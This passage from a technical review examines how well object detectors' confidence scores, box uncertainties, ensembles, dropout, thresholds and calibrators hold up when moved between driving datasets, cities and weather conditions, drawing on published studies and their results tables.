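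The datasets' class lists may also differ. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) treats this as a separate possible source of error instead of silently merging similar classes. Cityscapes and BDD100K are easy to match because BDD100K has all eight of Cityscapes' object classes and only two more. Objects365 has far more classes than COCO, many of them finer or rarer, so matching these two datasets takes more judgement.

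### KITTI and Cityscapes

A detector's accuracy can drop sharply between datasets from the same country. KITTI and Cityscapes both consist mainly of German street scenes, by day and in good weather, yet FCOS's AP50 for cars fell from 94.1 on KITTI to 37.4 on Cityscapes.

Much of that loss comes from the test images. The FCOS that Munir and colleagues trained on Cityscapes in 2021 reached an AP50 of only 69.7 on Cityscapes cars. If the two papers' results are comparable, about 24 of the 57 points would have been lost even with training on Cityscapes, because cars there are harder to find. The other 32 or so come from training on KITTI.

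The camera is an obvious difference between KITTI and Cityscapes. KITTI images are 1,242 by 375 pixels, more than three times as wide as they are tall, while Cityscapes images are twice as wide as they are tall. Munir and colleagues call the transfer between them "cross-camera adaptation", which describes it better than "geographic shift".

The definition of "car" also differs slightly between KITTI and Cityscapes. KITTI has a separate class for vans, while Cityscapes counts most vans as cars. If a detector has learned to ignore vans from KITTI's labels, each van it ignores can count as a missed car on Cityscapes. These misses lower recall and AP50 but do not affect D-ECE.

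KITTI's annotators also overlooked some objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the original labels of several datasets with rechecked ones. On KITTI, open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO scored higher with the rechecked labels, presumably because some of their correct boxes had counted as false positives. Of the datasets compared, Cityscapes needed the fewest changes.

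Missing labels in the original dataset can make calibration seem to improve when a detector moves to a new one. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes with an average score of 0.9, and 90 of them are on real cars. If KITTI's annotators missed six of those cars, measured precision is 0.84 and the detector looks overconfident by 0.06. The same performance on Cityscapes, with complete labels, would give a gap of zero. If the detector were underconfident, missing labels would hide part of its error on KITTI, and calibration would seem to worsen on Cityscapes.

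FCOS's D-ECE fell from 15.1 on KITTI to 13.0 on Cityscapes. Labelling differences could produce a drop of this size even if place and camera had no effect. A researcher could check this by recalculating D-ECE for the same saved boxes with the rechecked labels.

### Has anyone measured the effect of place alone?

To isolate the effect of location, a study would need to use the same cameras and labelling team in several cities, with similar weather and times of day. Almost no studies have measured calibration under these conditions.

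The closest test of a move to another city uses nuScenes, a dataset that one company recorded in Boston and Singapore with the same set of sensors. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated three-dimensional detectors on the Boston scenes and tested them in Singapore. Calibrators that adjust to how closely an object resembles the training data gave better class probabilities in Singapore than those that do not. This test compares ways of correcting the scores, and measuring how the move affects uncorrected scores would also require testing on held-out Boston scenes, with rain and darkness matched between the cities.

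The uncertainty estimates for box position remained reliable in Singapore. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to geometry, which changes less between places than appearance does. Results from separate datasets are very different. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) tested a lidar detector trained on KITTI on data from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Its AP was 45.2 when the boxes had to match only from above, but 11.9 when they also had to match in height. A detector trained on Waymo's own data reached 85.3 on the stricter test.

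The 2020 paper suggests that car height is hard to estimate after the move. Cars differ in size between Germany and the United States, which would be a real geographic effect, but differences in the lidar and labelling teams could also contribute. The paper measured accuracy, so it does not show whether the detector's confidence fell along with its performance.

Recent work on moving detectors between cities also concentrates on accuracy. *DRAFE* (2026) combines several detectors for a competition whose hidden test images come from both the training city and a new one. It avoids discarding too many low-scoring boxes because some of them are correct in the new city, but it does not measure how well the scores match precision.

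*Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) attributes the geographic shift between cities largely to differences in colour and brightness between camera sensors. Its remedy is to train on altered images so that the detector relies less on colour and more on shape. If this explanation is right, using the same camera in both cities would remove much of the apparent effect of place.

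In *DrIFT*, Dadboud, Azad and colleagues (2024) argue that combining existing datasets mixes several uncontrolled shifts. They built a drone-detection dataset with 14 separate domains, so that a researcher can change the viewpoint, season, weather or background while keeping other conditions as similar as possible. Their measures include D-ECE. They did not vary place, but a driving dataset built the same way could include it and allow a better experiment.

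## Do box uncertainty, ensembles and dropout give better warning than the score?

A confidence score comes from a single run of a single network and gives no separate estimate of how far each edge of the box may be from the real edge. Three common methods give more information about uncertainty. A variance network is a set of extra layers that predicts how far off each edge is likely to be. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same image and uses their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network on the image many times, with different units switched off at random, and uses the spread of the results.

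These signals are useful as a warning only if they rise when the predictions get worse, and by the right amount.

### How to score an uncertainty estimate

A proper scoring rule scores a predicted probability distribution against the actual outcome. The true distribution gets the best expected score, so overstating or understating the uncertainty can't improve it. Lower scores are better for the two rules used here.

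Suppose that a detector predicts that an edge is at pixel μ with a standard deviation of σ, and that the true edge is at z. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), leaving out a constant, is

$$\text{NLL} = \ln\sigma + \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The energy score draws two random positions, Z and Z′, from the predicted distribution:

$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\,|Z - z| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|Z - Z'|$$

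NLL depends only on the probability the detector assigned to the exact true position, while the energy score also rewards probability assigned close to it. The table shows the average NLL and average energy score for a detector whose edge errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 pixels.

| Predicted standard deviation | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels (too confident) | 2.69 | 2.44 |
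| 4 pixels (correct) | 1.89 | 2.26 |
| 8 pixels (too cautious) | 2.20 | 2.62 |

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the energy score both favour the correct value, but NLL penalises overconfidence more heavily, while the energy score penalises excess caution more heavily. This difference matters when researchers use either one to train a detector.

The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) can worsen on shifted images even when the uncertainty remains reliable. If fog doubles the errors to 8 pixels and the predicted standard deviation also doubles, NLL still rises from 1.89 to 2.58 because the boxes are less precise. If the predicted standard deviation stays at 4 pixels, NLL rises to 3.39. Distinguishing less precise boxes from unreliable uncertainty requires a calibration error for boxes, which checks, for example, whether 80% of the true edges fall inside the detector's 80% intervals.

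### Predicted box variances on COCO and OpenImages

Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, added variance networks to DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They trained each detector on COCO separately with each of three losses: negative log-likelihood, the energy score and direct moment matching. Direct moment matching fits the variance to the squared error but is not a proper scoring rule.

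Their corrupted test sets are copies of the COCO validation images at severities 1, 3 and 5. Each image was assigned one of 18 corruptions in rotation and kept it at every severity. They also used 9,351 OpenImages photographs that contain COCO's classes and another 1,852 that contain none.

Harakeh and Waslander sorted the boxes by their overlap with real objects, counting those with an IoU of at least 0.5 as correct, those between 0.1 and 0.5 as poorly placed, and the rest as false. On shifted images, the scores for class probabilities got worse in all three groups. The scores for box positions got worse for correct and poorly placed boxes, while false boxes have no true position to compare with. Harakeh and Waslander chart these results without giving exact values for each severity, but they give the calibration errors for OpenImages.

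| Detector | Training loss | AP, COCO | AP, OpenImages | Box calibration error, COCO | Box calibration error, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Energy score | 40.0 | 39.3 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| DETR | NLL | 37.1 | 35.2 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| RetinaNet | Energy score | 36.0 | 35.0 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| RetinaNet | NLL | 35.1 | 34.6 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Faster R-CNN | Energy score | 37.3 | 34.8 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
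| Faster R-CNN | NLL | 37.1 | 34.3 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

With the energy score, the box calibration error more than doubled for all three detectors, although AP fell by less than three points. The calibration error of the class probabilities rose by 36% to 72%, so box uncertainty was no more stable than class confidence.

The box calibration error of DETR and RetinaNet trained with NLL fell on OpenImages. Both detectors predicted large variances whether or not a box was accurate, so the larger box errors on OpenImages probably matched those variances more closely. Underconfident scores can seem to improve on corrupted images in the same way. Both detectors still had a higher calibration error than their counterparts trained with the energy score.

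Harakeh and Waslander also tested whether uncertainty rose under shift. For false boxes, the predicted spread was lowest on COCO, higher on shifted images and highest on photographs without any COCO class. The exception was DETR trained with moment matching, which did not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Uncertainty therefore usually rose as it should, but false boxes have no true positions to compare against, so the test can't show whether it rose enough.

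Another weakness of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN is that their predicted spread peaked for boxes with an IoU of about 0.5 and was smaller for boxes that fitted even worse, so some of the worst boxes looked more certain than mediocre ones. Both detectors learn box positions mainly from candidates with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9, so the variance network is trained on few poor boxes. DETR learns from the whole range, and its predicted spread fell steadily as the fit improved. A test limited to well-placed boxes will miss this problem, which may be why Feng and colleagues found little change in box uncertainty on KITTI and Lyft.

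### Ensembles and dropout on single road objects

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, compared ensembles and dropout on a simpler task than detection. They cut single road objects out of BDD100K photographs and trained separate networks to name the object and to draw its box. The ensemble had five members, and dropout used 20 passes.

They tested the networks on several kinds of shift:

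- cut-outs from KITTI
- 2,000 Canadian cut-outs of cars and pedestrians in real bad weather, mostly snow
- BDD100K cut-outs with light or heavy rain or fog added by software
- 438 rare cases, such as concrete mixers and people sitting down

Across three network designs, heavy rain harmed classification most and heavy fog harmed localisation most. Diet and colleagues explain that blurred outlines make it harder to place a box than to recognise the object. However, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three, drew slightly worse boxes in heavy rain (average IoU 0.77) than in heavy fog (0.78).

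The next table gives ConvNeXt-Tiny's classification results. The calibration error is the ordinary ECE for classifiers.

| Test images | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, dropout | ECE, single network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| KITTI | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
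| Real bad weather | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.936 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Rare cases | 0.895 | 0.913 | 0.854 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.067 |
| Heavy fog | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.816 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Heavy rain | 0.729 | 0.775 | 0.697 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

In heavy rain, the ensemble's accuracy fell by 19 points, but its calibration error rose only from 0.011 in-domain to 0.013. Dropout was less dependable, with a higher calibration error than the single network in real-world bad weather, heavy fog and rare cases.

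The single network's confidence was also a fairly good warning of rain. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so it was at least 0.937 in-domain and at most 0.761 in heavy rain. It therefore fell by at least 0.176, while accuracy fell by 0.22.

All three versions were more accurate on rare cases than in heavy fog or rain, but their confidence was less reliable. Even the ensemble's calibration error was four times its in-domain value. Part of the difference may arise because the tests on rare cases, KITTI and real bad weather cover only two classes instead of seven.

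The box results were much worse. The calibration errors below come from comparing predicted intervals with actual coverage, so they are not comparable with the ECE values above. The single network has no column because it gives no box uncertainty.

| Test images | IoU, ensemble | IoU, dropout | Box calibration error, ensemble | Box calibration error, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.299 | 0.171 |
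| Real bad weather | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.331 | 0.187 |
| Rare cases | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.271 | 0.206 |
| Heavy fog | 0.797 | 0.783 | 0.269 | 0.242 |
| Heavy rain | 0.768 | 0.739 | 0.281 | 0.296 |

The ensemble's box calibration error changed little only because it was already high in-domain. Its members probably agreed too closely. The in-domain NLL was 12.6, whereas a standard deviation suited to errors of about 6 pixels would give about 3. Dropout had better box uncertainty in-domain but lost this advantage as conditions worsened, and its error was 73% higher in heavy rain than in-domain.

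How well dropout works also depends on which layers use it. Using it only in the layers after the backbone worked well for classification in most conditions but gave poor box uncertainty under every shift. For rare cases, using it in the last layer was better for classification. An engineer would have to choose the layers before knowing which shift the car will encounter.

### Ensembles and dropout in full detectors

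The networks that Diet and colleagues tested always receive exactly one object. A full detector can also miss objects or draw false boxes, and an ensemble of detectors must match boxes from different members that belong to the same object.

*GroupEnsemble* (2026) compares a single DETR-type detector with dropout and ensemble versions on Cityscapes. The D-ECE covers boxes scoring above 0.3.

| Version | D-ECE, clear | D-ECE, fog | AP, clear | AP, fog | Time per image |
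|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 11.8 | 17.1 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 10.7 ms |
| Dropout | 10.9 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 26.4 | 18.4 ms |
| Ensemble | 9.8 | 12.1 | 38.8 | 26.4 | 53.4 ms |

In simulated fog, the ensemble was almost as well calibrated as the single detector was in clear weather. It was hardly more accurate than the single detector in fog, so its main benefit was more realistic confidence. But its calibration error rose by 23% in fog, and it took five times as long to run.

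The same comparison shows why the choice of metric matters. Besides D-ECE, it uses probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which combines class and box uncertainty, with higher values being better. The single detector's PDQ was 9.4 in clear weather and 9.5 in fog, even though its AP fell by 31%. Harakeh and Waslander show that PDQ is not a proper scoring rule. In their example, its position component scores a box higher when each edge is 15 pixels off than when each edge is 14 pixels off.

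Ensembles and dropout can also make a detector less accurate and worse calibrated. In their 2026 nuScenes study, Beemelmanns and colleagues combined six 3D detectors and, separately, six dropout passes of one detector. They tested both methods only on unaltered data. For the camera detector, the ensemble lowered AP from 38.3 to 33.2 and raised D-ECE from 8.6 to 9.1. Dropout lowered AP to 36.9 and raised D-ECE to 9.5.

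The problem was that the software combined boxes by grouping nearby ones of the same class. This works when objects are far apart but merges neighbouring traffic cones or barriers in a crowded scene. Using 12 detectors or passes instead of six did not help.

### Predicted variance and familiarity on corrupted nuScenes data

A variance network avoids this grouping step because it predicts an uncertainty for each box. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the calibration of position uncertainty by its miscalibration area, the average gap between the intervals' stated and actual coverage. On unaltered camera data, this gap was 4.4 percentage points for the variance network, 28.9 for the ensemble and 35.9 for dropout.

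They also tried estimating how familiar each object is to the detector. A DETR-type detector represents each possible object as a list of numbers called a query. The researchers recorded the queries of correctly detected training objects and modeled how densely they fill each part of the query space. A new query in a sparse region suggests an unfamiliar object, and the software then adjusts the predicted variance or the confidence score.

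The table shows the miscalibration area for the position of the box's centre. "Rescaled" means a post-hoc calibrator fitted on unaltered data adjusts the variances separately for each class.

| Uncertainty estimate | Camera, unaltered | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, unaltered | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance network | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Variance network, rescaled | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
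| Rescaled and adjusted for familiarity | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The familiarity adjustment gave the best results on corrupted data, but its error was still more than twice as high as on unaltered data. The error of the uncorrected variances changed least in relative terms, mainly because it was higher to begin with.

The loss used to train these variances is equivalent to NLL. Training the camera detector with the energy score instead gave a higher miscalibration area on both unaltered (6.9) and corrupted (8.2) data. The advantage that Harakeh and Waslander found for the energy score therefore does not extend to every detector.

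The familiarity adjustment improved the calibration of class confidence only slightly on average. With isotonic regression fitted separately for each class, it lowered the camera detector's D-ECE on corrupted data from 7.4 to 7.2. D-ECE fell from 8.4 to 6.5 in darkness but rose from 5.9 to 6.9 in fog.

The researchers limited how far familiarity could change a correction. A looser limit lets the software respond more strongly to a shift but can harm calibration on ordinary images. They chose the limit using unaltered data, so it may not suit the conditions the car encounters.

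Position uncertainty was less reliable under the shift from Boston to Singapore than under corruption. The miscalibration area in Singapore was 10.1 without correction and 8.4 with rescaling and the familiarity adjustment. These figures are about twice those for corrupted data, although Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the position estimates as robust in Singapore. Training on the Boston scenes alone may explain some of the difference.

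### A reliability score for the whole image

A car could also use one number to judge whether to trust the detector on a whole image. In DETR-type detectors, the gap in confidence between the main prediction for an object and its duplicates narrows on hard images, and Park and colleagues used this gap to build such a score:

$$\text{reliability} = \overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{kept}} - \lambda\,\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{rest}}$$

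Reliability is the average confidence of the predictions the system keeps, minus a constant λ times the average confidence of those it discards. Suppose the two averages are 0.7 and 0.02 on a clear image and 0.6 and 0.06 on a foggy one. With λ = 5, reliability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while the average confidence of the kept predictions falls only from 0.7 to 0.6.

Park and colleagues tested four detectors trained on COCO and measured the linear correlation between the score and the detector's AP on each image. The table gives the range across the four detectors.

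| Score for the image | COCO | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence of boxes above 0.3 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.20–0.26 |
| Reliability score | 0.59–0.66 | 0.36–0.44 | 0.28–0.35 |
| Reliability score with ideal selection | 0.65–0.70 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.61–0.67 |

The reliability score did better than average confidence did on all three datasets, but its correlation with per-image AP was only about half as high in fog as on COCO. Most of that drop came with the move from COCO to Cityscapes, before any fog was added. Even the highest correlation in fog, 0.35, means the score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in AP between images.

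The last row uses the true labels to select the prediction that best matches each object. With that selection, the correlation stayed above 0.6 even in fog. The detector's outputs therefore still contained useful information about reliability, but the threshold set on COCO images no longer selected the right predictions.

### Does uncertainty rise enough?

A detector's uncertainty often rises under shift, but usually by too little. Suppose its 90% intervals for box edges are correct in clear weather, and its edge errors then double under shift. If the intervals stay the same width, they will contain only 59% of the true edges. If they widen by half, they will contain 78%, so the detector will still be overconfident.

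Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, found this kind of overconfidence across a wide range of tasks. Their networks predicted a single number from an image, such as how many cells it contained, rather than drawing boxes. They tested ten methods, including ensembles, for producing intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values. All ten were well calibrated without a shift but became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. In one test, the training images contained between 50 and 150 cells and the test images between 1 and 200.

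No method in these studies kept its in-domain quality under every shift. Ensembles came closest for class confidence. They lost almost no quality in heavy rain on single objects and a moderate amount in simulated fog with full detectors. Ovadia and colleagues found the same pattern for image classifiers. No method did as well for box positions as ensembles did for class confidence.

These signals also do not solve the problem of missed objects. An ensemble's final output may omit a pedestrian that only one member finds. Beemelmanns and colleagues' software, for example, discarded any group containing only one box, so it dropped any object that just one of the six detectors had found.

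## What happens when a threshold or correction set in clear conditions is kept?

A deployed detector needs a fixed operating threshold. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives 0.5 as an example. Engineers normally choose the threshold on held-out images from the training dataset, and they may fit a post-hoc calibrator on the same images. The threshold and calibrator then stay the same when the weather or the city changes.

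The best threshold differs between detectors even without a shift. In their 2023 study of self-aware detectors, Oksuz and colleagues found that LRP error on COCO was lowest at a threshold of about 0.7 for Faster R-CNN and about 0.3 for ATSS, a one-stage detector. At a threshold of 0.5, ATSS returned only two boxes per image, although the images contain 7.3 objects on average. Fog or darkness can also make a detector return too few boxes if it pushes the scores of correct boxes below a threshold that worked in clear weather.

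### Thresholds from nuImages on BDD100K

In the same study, Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and ATSS to find pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles in driving images from nuImages. For each class, they chose the threshold with the lowest LRP error on nuImages validation images. They kept these thresholds when testing on BDD45K, a set of 45,000 BDD100K images that includes night scenes and bad weather, and on copies of those images corrupted by software at severities 1, 3 and 5.

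In the table, LaECE is the calibration error that remained after a linear calibrator, also fitted on nuImages, had corrected the scores.

| Detector | Test images | Precision | Recall | LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | BDD45K | 86.8% | 41.9% | 9.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD45K, corrupted | 87.8% | 25.3% | 7.2 |
| ATSS | BDD45K | 85.8% | 44.3% | 8.8 |
| ATSS | BDD45K, corrupted | 85.7% | 27.5% | 6.8 |

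Both detectors missed more than half of the objects on BDD45K and almost three quarters on the corrupted copies. The IoU cut-off was only 0.1, so few of these misses can be objects that the detectors found but outlined badly. The boxes they returned were mostly correct. Corruption barely changed precision and lowered the calibration error (LaECE), so an engineer who monitored only those two measures would have seen no sign of trouble.

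Some of the missed objects would have been hard to find at any threshold, but the thresholds were probably too high. The threshold with the lowest LRP error usually gives similar precision and recall. When the researchers moved a Faster R-CNN from COCO to Objects365, the two were fairly close, with precision at 51.5% and recall at 47.7%. On BDD45K, precision was about twice recall, which suggests that a lower threshold would have found more objects without adding too many false boxes.

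The researchers also calculated the best thresholds for BDD45K, which differed from the nuImages thresholds, most clearly for bicycles. Labelling may explain part of the difference, because nuImages has one box around a bicycle and its rider, while BDD100K has separate boxes for them, which the researchers had to merge. They compared only the thresholds, so it is unclear how much recall the better ones would have recovered.

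### Rejecting whole images

These detectors could also reject an entire image if its uncertainty was too high. Oksuz and colleagues calculated this uncertainty by subtracting each of the three highest box scores from 1 and averaging the results. To set the rejection limit without collecting unfamiliar images, they blacked out the labelled objects in the nuImages validation images and chose the limit that best separated the altered images from the originals.

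This worked well for recognising images without road users, such as photographs of house numbers or wild animals. Faster R-CNN rejected 88% of them and accepted 94% of BDD45K images. Image uncertainty also rose with the severity of corruption, and AP was lower on images with higher uncertainty.

Rejecting images did little to reduce detection errors on those with familiar objects. With a stricter rejection limit, a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO rejected 82% of the images without familiar objects instead of 72%, but its LRP error changed only from 74.8 to 74.9 on Objects365 and from 84.7 to 84.4 on corrupted copies. In the driving test, recall on corrupted images was only about 25%, even though the detectors could reject the most severely corrupted ones without penalty.

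The three highest scores provide little information about missed objects. If a detector finds three cars with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the image's uncertainty is only 0.10, and the system accepts the image no matter how many pedestrians the detector missed.

### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

An engineer can choose a threshold that limits the share of missed objects, rather than one that gives the best overall compromise. Taylor and colleagues did this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled calibration images. They used YOLOv8x, a large one-stage detector trained on COCO, without retraining it.

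For each calibration image, they computed the share of objects without a matching box above the threshold τ. The average over n images is the miss rate R̂(τ). The method then picks the highest threshold that stays within a budget α:

$$\hat{\tau} = \max\left\{\tau : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

The added 1/(n+1) accounts for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image. With 99 calibration images, the measured miss rate can be at most 19.2% to keep the expected miss rate on a new image within a 20% limit.

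Taylor and colleagues' method builds on *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, whose loss compares the number of boxes kept with the number of objects. Under that loss, a false box can offset a missed pedestrian. Taylor and colleagues prevent this by requiring each box to match an object.

The guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, which in practice means it could have come from the same pool. A night image is not exchangeable with images from clear days. The table shows Taylor and colleagues' results with a budget of 20%.

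| Test images | Threshold set on | Objects missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All DAWN weather together | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each weather type | The same weather type | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | The same night condition | Within 20% | 43–117 |

With the shared DAWN threshold, the miss rate in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 random splits of the data, so an unlucky split doesn't explain the result. The calibration pool included fog images, but the guarantee covered only the average miss rate over the whole pool. Easier weather can bring that average down while the miss rate in fog stays above the budget. A driver may spend an hour in fog, and the average over all weather doesn't describe the risk during that hour.

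Separate thresholds restored the budget at night but produced many false boxes. If a night image has 12 objects, about the average in BDD45K, a detector might find 80% of them and add 117 false boxes. Only about one in thirteen of its boxes would then be correct, so planning software could not brake for all of them.

The drawback is so large partly because the detector misses 11% to 18% of the objects even when it keeps boxes with scores as low as 0.001. With a 20% limit on misses, the threshold can therefore add only 2 to 9 percentage points. A 10% limit would be impossible to meet.

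Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the current condition, and the researchers' attempts to recognise the weather from camera images did not isolate fog.

Their results also support keeping one threshold in some cases. When they minimised the combined cost of misses and false alarms instead of fixing a miss budget, thresholds for each weather type gave no real gain, with costs between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of a single threshold. The best threshold then depends on how likely a box with a score near it is to be correct. If a box with a score of 0.2 is about as likely to be correct by night as by day, the same threshold is best in both, even though the detector misses more objects at night. However, they set the single threshold on BDD100K training images from all conditions, so this result does not show that a threshold set only on clear-day images would do as well.

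### A threshold with a limit on wrong boxes

The opposite approach limits the share of wrong boxes and accepts the missed objects that result. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether such a limit still holds when conditions change. They used ensembles of a lidar detector on KITTI and nuScenes and counted only cars. The system rejected any box whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The target was a maximum for the share of accepted boxes that were wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames.

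They selected thresholds in one condition and used them unchanged in another. They did this in both directions between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two datasets, each with its own detector. When they treated every frame as independent evidence, some thresholds broke the limit at far distance, in rain and after the change of dataset. When a transferred threshold met the limit, the system rejected most of the correct boxes.

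That second outcome is easy to overlook because a frame with no accepted boxes counts as having no wrong ones. A system that rejects nearly every box can therefore meet the target while missing most of the objects on the road. For this reason, Patel and Jung report the share of correct boxes that each successful threshold retains. The nuImages detectors on BDD45K had a milder form of the same problem, with high precision and low recall.

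In rain, the transferred threshold failed even though the uncertainty separated correct boxes from wrong ones as well as before. The researchers measured this separation with the area under the ROC curve, which, like AP, depends only on how the boxes rank. If rain raises or lowers all the uncertainties, the ranking can stay the same while a fixed threshold falls at the wrong point in it.

The evidence is weaker than the same number of independent frames would provide, because consecutive frames of one drive show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences, neither dataset had enough of them to show that any target limit was met, and the test no longer showed that any transfer broke one. Their test splits the accepted probability of error equally between wrongly finding that a threshold meets the limit and wrongly finding that the threshold breaks the limit.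 A sample of n independent sequences with no wrong boxes can therefore confirm a limit α only if (1 − α)ⁿ is at most half of that probability. For a limit of 1% and an error probability of 5%, this requires at least 368 sequences in each condition.

### Does a correction fitted on clean images still help?

A post-hoc calibrator may make the scores of the remaining detections more trustworthy under shift, but it cannot recover missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted calibrators for Deformable DETR on clean validation images from COCO and Cityscapes, then applied them unchanged to the shifted test sets. The table gives LaECE0.

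| Test images | Raw scores | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Corrupted COCO | 14.6 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Objects365 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Corrupted Cityscapes | 21.4 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Isotonic regression lowered the error by 11.3 on clear Cityscapes images, by 8.5 in fog and by 5.0 under corruption. The correction still helped in the last two conditions, but the error left on corrupted images was almost twice the 9.0 left on clear ones. An engineer who knew only the clear result would expect far more reliable confidence scores than the car would get on corrupted images.

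On Objects365, both calibrators made LaECE0 slightly worse, but the box-by-box measure, LaACE0, improved, from 35.8 to 33.3 with isotonic regression. Individual scores moved closer to the IoU of their boxes, while the averages for each class and bin moved further away.

Accuracy stayed where it was. In fog, Deformable DETR had an LRP error of 69.4 with raw scores and 69.5 with corrected ones.

Oksuz and colleagues showed when a correction is likely to carry over. They fitted a linear calibrator for each class on COCO or nuImages and applied it to the new dataset. RS R-CNN is a two-stage detector trained to rank its boxes well.

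| Detector | Fitted on | Tested on | LaECE, raw | LaECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | nuImages | BDD45K | 26.5 | 9.8 |
| ATSS | nuImages | BDD45K | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | Objects365 | 43.3 | 17.7 |
| RS R-CNN | COCO | Objects365 | 32.0 | 17.4 |
| ATSS | COCO | Objects365 | 15.7 | 16.8 |
| Deformable DETR | COCO | Objects365 | 15.9 | 15.7 |

On Objects365, the four detectors had errors between 15.7 and 43.3 before calibration and between 15.7 and 17.7 after it. The calibrators removed the large errors that the detectors already had on COCO, but they could not have learned from COCO how to correct the error that remained. ATSS and Deformable DETR started near that remaining level, so calibration could reduce their errors only slightly.

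The driving results fit this explanation. Faster R-CNN's raw LaECE was 23.5 on nuImages and 26.5 on BDD45K, and it was overconfident on both, so a calibrator that lowered its scores for nuImages also suited BDD100K. ATSS was underconfident on BDD45K, and its calibrator helped too. A correction can still work in a new place if the detector's confidence is off in the same direction and by a similar amount as before, but checking this requires labelled images from the new place.

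### Fitting on the wrong dataset

Fitting a calibrator on a different dataset can also worsen a detector's calibration on the kind of images it was trained on. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on Objects365 for a Deformable DETR trained on COCO. On COCO images, this correction raised the detector's D-ECE from 12.8 to 14.2, while the same kind of calibrator fitted on COCO lowered it to 1.3.

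Munir and colleagues and several others fitted temperature scaling on Objects365 for detectors trained on COCO, and on BDD100K for detectors trained on Cityscapes. This choice of calibration images partly explains why temperature scaling did poorly in their comparisons with training methods such as TCD and Cal-DETR.

Thresholds from the wrong dataset also reduced accuracy. Deformable DETR had an LRP error of 61.5 on COCO when its temperature scaling and thresholds came from Objects365, compared with 57.3 when both came from COCO. On Cityscapes, taking both from BDD100K raised LRP error from 57.2 to 60.3. LaECE0 differed by at most 0.2 in either case, so the wrong thresholds could not be detected from the calibration error.

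### When the corrected score makes the decision

An error in the correction matters most when a system uses the corrected score as a probability in a cost rule. Taylor and colleagues trained a model on 21,831 BDD100K frames to estimate the probability that each box is correct, using the box's score, size and position, and other detector outputs. On BDD100K validation images, the model's average calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points.

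In DAWN's fog, the model's probabilities were too low. If a designer accepts ten false alarms to avoid one missed object, the car should keep every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%. Among fog boxes with predicted probabilities near this threshold, 17% were correct. On average, dropping such a box causes 0.17 misses, equivalent to 1.7 false alarms, while keeping it causes 0.83 false alarms. The car therefore discards boxes just below the threshold that it should have kept, in weather where the detector already misses more objects.

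## Why can calibration error stay flat while accuracy collapses?

Several detectors in these tests lost a third or more of their accuracy while their calibration error barely changed or fell. This can happen because the scores adjusted to the harder images, or because of which boxes the calculation includes.

### Missed objects don't count

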